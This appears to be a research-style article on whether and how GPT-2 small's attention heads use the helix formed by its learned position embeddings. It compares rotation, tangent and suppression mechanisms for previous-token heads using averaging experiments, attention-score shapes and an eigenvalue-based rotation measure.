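The helix in GPT-2's position table affects the model's predictions only if attention heads use it. Its shape would let a head attend to the token a fixed distance back from any position. Experiments on GPT-2 small suggest that several early heads use a rougher method that favours the most recent tokens and suppresses the current one. The head that attends most exclusively to the previous token hardly depends on exact position vectors.

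### Rotation as a look-back operation

On a helix, moving k tokens along is the same rotation from every starting point, apart from a shift along the axis. An attention head can build that rotation into its matrix M, the product W_Qᵀ W_K. Take one wave of radius R that turns by an angle ω per token. Let M rotate vectors by ωk in the plane of the wave and ignore every other direction, including the axis. M then turns the position vector of place j into that of place j + k, so the position term of the attention score becomes

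pᵢᵀ M pⱼ = R² cos ω(i − j − k)

The score peaks at j = i − k, exactly k tokens back, whether i is 50 or 900. A comment on *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia's July 2023 post, suggested that the structure lets a head do this, perhaps for several distances. In GPT-2 small, M has rank at most 64, so a head can use up to 32 such planes and could give each wave its own weight and angle.

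A slow wave makes it difficult for a head to single out one token because the wave's peak is very flat. With a period of 100 tokens, one step turns the vector by 3.6°, and the score one token off the peak is only 0.2% lower. For the fastest wave reported for ALBERT, which has a period of 10.4 tokens, it is 17.5% lower. A head exponentiates its scores to obtain attention weights, so a lead of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) gives one token twice the weight of another. For the target to get twice the weight of each neighbour, the peak score must be about 350 with the slow wave, but only about 4 with the fast one.

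*Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position* (Yamamoto and Matsuzaki, 2023) describes this operation in models trained, like BERT, to fill in hidden words. The learned position vectors contain sinusoid-like waves, which carry over into the queries and keys. Some heads then shift the phases of these waves so that attention concentrates on tokens at particular distances. Shifting a wave's phase is the same as rotating by ωk. These models have no causal mask, so a head that attends to the neighbour on one side must have a score that peaks there. GPT-2's mask blocks attention to all later tokens, which makes another method possible.

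### What first-layer heads take from the table

The use of position is easiest to see in the first layer, because its input contains only token embeddings and position vectors. *positional kernels of attention heads* writes a head's key at place i as

key[i] = E[i] + P[i]

where P[i] is a fixed position part and E[i] is the remainder, which depends on the text. For a query q, and leaving aside the constant √dₕ, the attention weight before normalisation is

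exp(q · key[i]) = exp(q · E[i]) · exp(q · P[i])

The head's attention is therefore a preference for certain content multiplied by a preference for certain positions. This split follows directly from the weights in the first layer, but it is only a heuristic in later layers, because there the model also has position information that depends on the text, such as the number of the current sentence.

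*contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2* applies this kind of split to GPT-2 small. Six first-layer heads share one positional pattern: their attention to earlier tokens decays exponentially over about 50 tokens. Together they compute approximately a bag of the last 50 tokens, which records which tokens occurred but not their order. For this, they need the position vectors only to distinguish recent tokens from distant ones.

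Kamoda and colleagues decompose first-layer attention to study detokenization, the process by which early layers join the pieces of a word or phrase. Earlier studies had found heads that attend to other pieces of the same word, but had not separated attention due to the pieces themselves from attention due to a general preference for nearby positions. The decomposition separates the two using only the model's weights.

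The first layer's query and key matrices also align with the strongest directions of the position table far more closely than expected by chance. Song and Zhong looked at later layers as well, and found that the query-key matrix M in many GPT-2 heads contains a low-rank part aligned with the position directions. A head with such a part can respond to position, but the alignment doesn't show that M rotates the position vectors, or how much the head's attention would change without those vectors.

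In the smaller, two-layer attention-only model whose position vectors form a helix, head L0H3 (layer 0, head 3, counting from zero) attends to the previous token even in sequences of random tokens. The causal mask gives a first-layer head no information about the order of earlier tokens, so L0H3 can identify the previous token only by reading the position vectors precisely.

### GPT-2 works with a blurred position table

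In August 2023, a month after plotting the helix, Yedidia tested how precise GPT-2 small's position vectors need to be. He divided the table into groups of 5, 10 or 20 neighbouring rows and replaced each row with its group's average, so all positions in a group had the same vector. The output hardly changed. Performance started to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100 rows.

One of his prompts contained about a dozen requests to repeat a string exactly, each followed by the correct reply, and ended with a request to repeat "apple orange". GPT-2 gave "apple" or a variant of it more than 99% probability as the next word. When the string was "orange apple", it gave the same probability to "orange". Both results held after the averaging, although the two words could now have identical position vectors. Three heads that attend mainly to the previous token, L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11, also kept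 their attention patterns.

Averaging ten neighbouring rows leaves a slow helix almost intact. On a wave with a period of 341 tokens, averaging moves the points only 0.1% closer to the centre. On a wave with a period of 10.4 tokens, it moves them about 95% closer, so the wave almost disappears. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-2 can do without fast waves on these prompts, but it doesn't test whether the model needs the slow helix. It also suggests that the jitter Scherlis noticed on top of the waves matters little, since averaging would remove most of it. Yedidia reported example outputs and attention patterns, not the average loss over a large sample of text, so he could have missed a small overall increase in loss.

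A few first-layer heads depend on the detail. Yedidia published plots for all 144 heads and, after a quick look, wrote that averaging made little difference to most of them but was important for L0H4 and L0H7.

With the table blurred, the order of tokens within a group has to come from another source, and Yedidia proposed the causal mask. If early heads spread their attention over all earlier tokens, their outputs differ by position, and later heads can use those differences. To test this, he left the position table intact but prevented every fifth position from attending to the position before it in layers 0 to 3. The change disrupted the attention pattern of L4H11. This shows that L4H11 depends on earlier attention to the previous token, but not which earlier heads matter, because the change affected both the heads that spread their attention widely and the early previous-token heads.

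The mask could restore the order if a head averages the position vectors of roughly the last 50 tokens, as the six first-layer heads might. Each new token would move this average about a fiftieth of the way towards the current position vector, which is well ahead of it along the curve. The average would then advance by a similar amount at every token, even though the blurred rows change only at every tenth token. Once the groups are as long as the averaging window, the average moves unevenly. That may be why performance breaks down with groups of 50 to 100, but no published experiment tests this.

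### A different helix in later layers

Heads in later layers also receive a position signal that differs from the original table. To measure it, Yedidia gave GPT-2 a prompt of 1,024 copies of one token, such as "hello", took the residual stream at a chosen layer, and subtracted its average over all positions. He called the result the extended positional embeddings. Before the first layer, this gives the position table minus its mean. At later layers, the embeddings were almost the same whichever token he repeated.

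The extended position vectors also form a helix, in nearly the same three-dimensional space as the original vectors. The angles between the two spaces are 8°, 9° and 10°, so any vector in one keeps at least 97% of its squared length when projected onto the other. But the two helices follow different paths within that space, so a probe fitted to the original table could misread positions in the middle of the network even though it uses the right directions.

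Some of the overlap follows from the architecture, since the later residual stream still contains the original position vector. The attention and feed-forward blocks add the difference between the curves. The later vectors have about a third as many entries far from zero, so the blocks also change which columns carry the signal. Yedidia had no explanation for this. The curve may look somewhat different in ordinary text, because the input here repeats one word 1,024 times and every token matches every other.

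Yedidia repeated the averaging on the extended vectors, in groups of ten, once just before L2H2 and once just before L4H11. This badly damaged L2H2's attention pattern but had little effect on L4H11's. L2H2 thus needs precise position vectors in the residual stream. It could tolerate a blurred position table because earlier layers can apparently produce precise vectors from one.

### Following the slope instead of the peak

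GPT-2 small's attention heads vary in how strongly they attend to the previous token. Of the 144 heads, 69 attend more on average to the previous token than to the token at any other distance. To compare these heads, Yedidia divided the average attention at the second-strongest distance by that at the strongest. The ratio is 0.01 for L4H11, 0.18 for L5H6, and 0.33 for both L2H2 and L3H3, so in L2H2 the previous token gets three times as much attention as the token at the second-strongest distance.

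The scores of L2H2 before the mask removes later tokens show how it attends to the previous token. Near the current token, the scores keep rising towards later positions, and a token several places ahead scores higher than the previous one. If the head used the look-back rotation, the scores would peak one token back. The mask alone would leave the current token with the highest score, but L2H2 also gives a low score to any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself. The previous token therefore has the highest remaining score.

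Yedidia describes the rising part as a query that points along the tangent of the helix instead of towards a point on it. For a single wave, the position term is then

R² sin ω(j − i)

This is the look-back formula with a different angle. It places the peak a quarter of a turn ahead, among tokens that the mask removes, and uses the steep side of the wave. Near the current token, one step changes the score by sin ω, as a share of its maximum, compared with 1 − cos ω at the peak. The ratio is

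sin ω / (1 − cos ω) = cot(ω/2)

With a period of 100 tokens, this is 6.3% for the tangent against 0.2%, so the tangent separates neighbouring positions about 32 times better. The ratio is roughly the period divided by π, so it rises to about 109 with a period of 341 tokens.

A third option is to favour tokens close to the current one and suppress the current token itself. The table below compares the methods for a period of 100 tokens. The lead is the previous token's score minus the next-highest score, as a share of the maximum score. The last column gives the maximum score needed for the previous token to get twice the weight of the token with the next-highest score.

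| Method | Position term | Lead | Maximum score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak one token back | cos ω(i − j − 1) | 0.2% | 351 |
| Closeness, current token suppressed | cos ω(i − j) | 0.6% | 117 |
| Tangent, current token suppressed | sin ω(j − i) | 6.3% | 11 |

A large lead matters because, according to Yedidia, token embeddings and the outputs of other parts of the network leak into the position directions. With a lead of 0.2%, even a small disturbance would make the head attend to the wrong token.

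If a head works by suppressing every token that matches the current one, it should fail when the same token occurs twice in a row, because it then suppresses the previous token as well. Yedidia saw such a failure at a repeated token in his sample text, in L4H11, which depends on the earlier heads.

On a pure rotation, however, the tangent works only over a limited range. With a period of 100 tokens, the score is higher for tokens 50 to 100 places back than for the previous token, and it peaks 75 places back. The head can exclude these tokens only by using a slower wave or the steady advance along the axis. With a slower wave alone, the range extends to half that wave's period.

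With the slope method, a head could attend to the previous token even if the position vectors lay on a straight line. It would give higher scores to later positions and suppress the current token based on its content. This also weakens the argument that the vectors curve because a line could not single out the previous token. A curve still has a benefit, because it allows larger steps between neighbouring positions without longer vectors.

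The mechanism also works only for the previous token. Suppressing the current token leaves the one before it as the most recent, so this suppression alone could not make a head look two tokens back. Researchers have described heads that do, and these would need a peak at that distance, suppression of the previous token as well, or help from earlier layers.

### How L4H11 finds the previous token

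Yedidia lists six previous-token heads in earlier layers (L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7), all of which have low scores for the current token. L4H11, also a previous-token head, instead has high scores for the previous token, visible as a bright line one step off the diagonal of its score matrix.

Yedidia argues that a head cannot raise attention to the previous token directly, and that L4H11 must therefore collect signals that the six earlier heads left in the residual stream. The first claim is too strong, because the look-back rotation does raise that score directly. But a line of high scores one token wide would require very fast waves, since slow ones would produce a broad band. The averaging experiment is better evidence that L4H11 relies on the earlier heads, because it kept its pattern even when ten neighbouring positions shared the same position signal.

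Yedidia then tested how L4H11 affects the model's predictions. Later layers contain induction heads, which help copy repeated text. An induction head attends to an earlier token that followed a copy of the current token, so it depends on information about what preceded each token. Yedidia prompted GPT-2 to repeat "ninja turtle pirate". After producing "ninja", the model gave "turtle" a 99% probability of coming next. Yedidia then changed L4H11's attention so that "pirate" appeared to follow "ninja", and doubled the head's output. GPT-2 now gave "pirate" 65% and "turtle" 26%.

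The change had little effect without the doubling. Yedidia suspects that later layers also use the outputs of the earlier previous-token heads, so the altered signal had to be strong enough to outweigh them. The test shows that L4H11 can change what the model copies, but at normal strength it is only one of several sources of information about the previous token.

### Evidence from the query-key matrices

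Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, looked for rotations in the matrix M itself. This preprint, from July 2026, is a different work from the survey of position encodings cited earlier. It uses the eigenvalues of M. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, while a rotation by an angle θ has the pair cos θ ± i sin θ. The measure

D = Σ |Im λ| / Σ |λ|

adds up the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues λ and divides by their total size. It is 0 for a symmetric matrix and 1 for a rotation by a quarter turn. For random matrices comparable to those of GPT-2, it is about 0.61.

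Li took the five strongest previous-token heads in each of seven models and ranked their D values among all heads of the same model. The table gives the median percentile of the five heads in each model. ALiBi is BLOOM's penalty for distance.

| Model | Position scheme | Median percentile of D |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned table | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned table | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned table | 14 |
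| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on 25% of entries | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on 25% of entries | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all entries | 79 |

All three models with RoPE rank above all four without it. If the schemes made no difference, this ranking would have a 1 in 35 chance of occurring (p = 0.029), the lowest p-value possible with seven models. Li explains the low values in models with learned position tables by suggesting that a head can find the previous token more simply, by matching the position vectors of adjacent positions. This operation is symmetric, like matching similar words.

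The strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B have similar profiles, even though the similarities between position vectors are periodic in GPT-2 and not in OPT-1.3B. The oscillations therefore don't seem to give these heads in GPT-2 a distinctive profile.

However, a low D is weak evidence against the look-back rotation. In the plane of a single wave, a rotation that looks one token back has D = sin ω, which is 0.06 for a period of 100 tokens and 0.02 for a period of 341. These values are small because neighbouring position vectors on a slow wave are so similar that matching them and rotating by one step are nearly the same operation. A look-back rotation would clearly raise D only on fast waves, such as one with a period of 10.4 tokens, where D is 0.57.

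The tangent method should look very different, because it rotates vectors by a quarter turn, which gives D = 1 in its plane. But a GPT-2 head can have up to 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and one plane accounts for only two of them. If the other 62 were real and equally large, the whole head would have D = 0.03. A head could use the tangent and still look non-rotational overall, especially if it uses most of its matrix to compare tokens or suppress matches.

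Li's interventions show that direction still matters in some of these heads. Any M is the sum of a symmetric part, whose score stays the same when i and j are swapped, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign. Removing the antisymmetric part from L4H11 raised the loss on a copying task by about 50%. Removing it from the induction head L5H1 raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77. Across all heads on ordinary text, removing the symmetric parts did 6.7 times as much damage as removing the antisymmetric parts, so the antisymmetric part is critical in only a few heads.

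Li trained small two-layer attention-only models from scratch on a task that requires induction, with five random seeds for each condition. Models with learned position tables solved the task after 600 steps by matching position vectors antisymmetrically. When a penalty forced M to be symmetric, the models still solved it, but took 1,740 steps on average. The symmetric solution combined a bias toward nearby positions with the causal mask. The solution that these small models learned faster is therefore not the one that the large models appear to have.

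### Collected signals or matched position vectors

Yedidia and Li agree that L4H11 supplies induction heads with information about the previous token. Li measured how strongly the query-key matrix of each induction head overlaps with the output of every earlier head. L4H11 had the strongest overlap of all 60 earlier heads for L5H1 and L5H5, and of all 72 for L6H9. Li's measurement uses only the weights, so it independently supports Yedidia's experiment with "ninja turtle pirate".

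Yedidia and Li disagree about where L4H11 gets that information. Li infers from the form of M that the head matches the position vectors of adjacent places, but doesn't test this by changing the vectors. Yedidia changed them directly, giving ten neighbours the same vector. If the head relied on matching these vectors, it should no longer have been able to tell the previous token from others in the group, but its behaviour hardly changed. Yedidia's account is therefore better supported for this head.

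The low D of L4H11 also fits Yedidia's account. According to Li, induction heads have a symmetric profile because an earlier head has already written the relevant information into the residual stream, so the induction head only has to match it. The same explanation could apply to L4H11 if it matches signals that the six earlier heads have written. For L2H2 and the other five, Li's proposal and the tangent remain separate possible explanations, but only the tangent explains why L2H2's scores keep rising beyond the current token.

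Neither study edits single frequencies in the position table. An experiment could remove one wave, leave the others in place, and measure the model's loss and each head's attention. If the early heads follow the tangent of the slow helix, removing its slow waves should flatten the rise in their scores, while removing fast waves should have little effect. If they rely on a narrow peak one token back, the fast waves should matter more. Averaging in groups of ten is a crude way to remove the fast waves, because it also turns the slow ones into steps.

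### What "GPT-2 encodes position as a helix" can mean

In GPT-2 small, medium and large, most rows of the position table trace a helix, with the exception of the early rows and those at the end. This describes the weights, and it is true whether or not any attention head uses the helix.

A probe can recover positions from the vectors, as Wang and Chen's linear regression did, but it may use directions that no attention head reads. Its success also doesn't depend on the vectors forming a helix.

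The strongest claim is that GPT-2 uses the helix to make predictions. The evidence for it differs from head to head.

| Heads in GPT-2 small | What they use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0H4, L0H7 | Fine detail in the position table | Averaging the rows changes their attention |
| Six heads in layer 0 | Rough distance, over about 50 tokens | First-layer scores split into position and content |
| L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3, L3H7 | The later helix, with the current token suppressed | Shape of the scores; averaging the later vectors damages L2H2 |
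| L4H11 | Mainly signals from earlier heads | Averaging the later vectors does little |

L0H4 and L0H7 meet the standard of use for the original table, though the published experiment doesn't show which feature of its rows they need. L2H2 meets the standard for the position signal in later layers, and the other five early previous-token heads probably do too, since their scores have the same form. L4H11 meets it only indirectly, through the heads that feed into it. The tangent account gives the curve a specific function in L2H2, but position vectors along a straight line could serve the same purpose if the steps between them were large enough. No published experiment has shown that any head in GPT-2 needs the steady rotation that makes the curve a helix.
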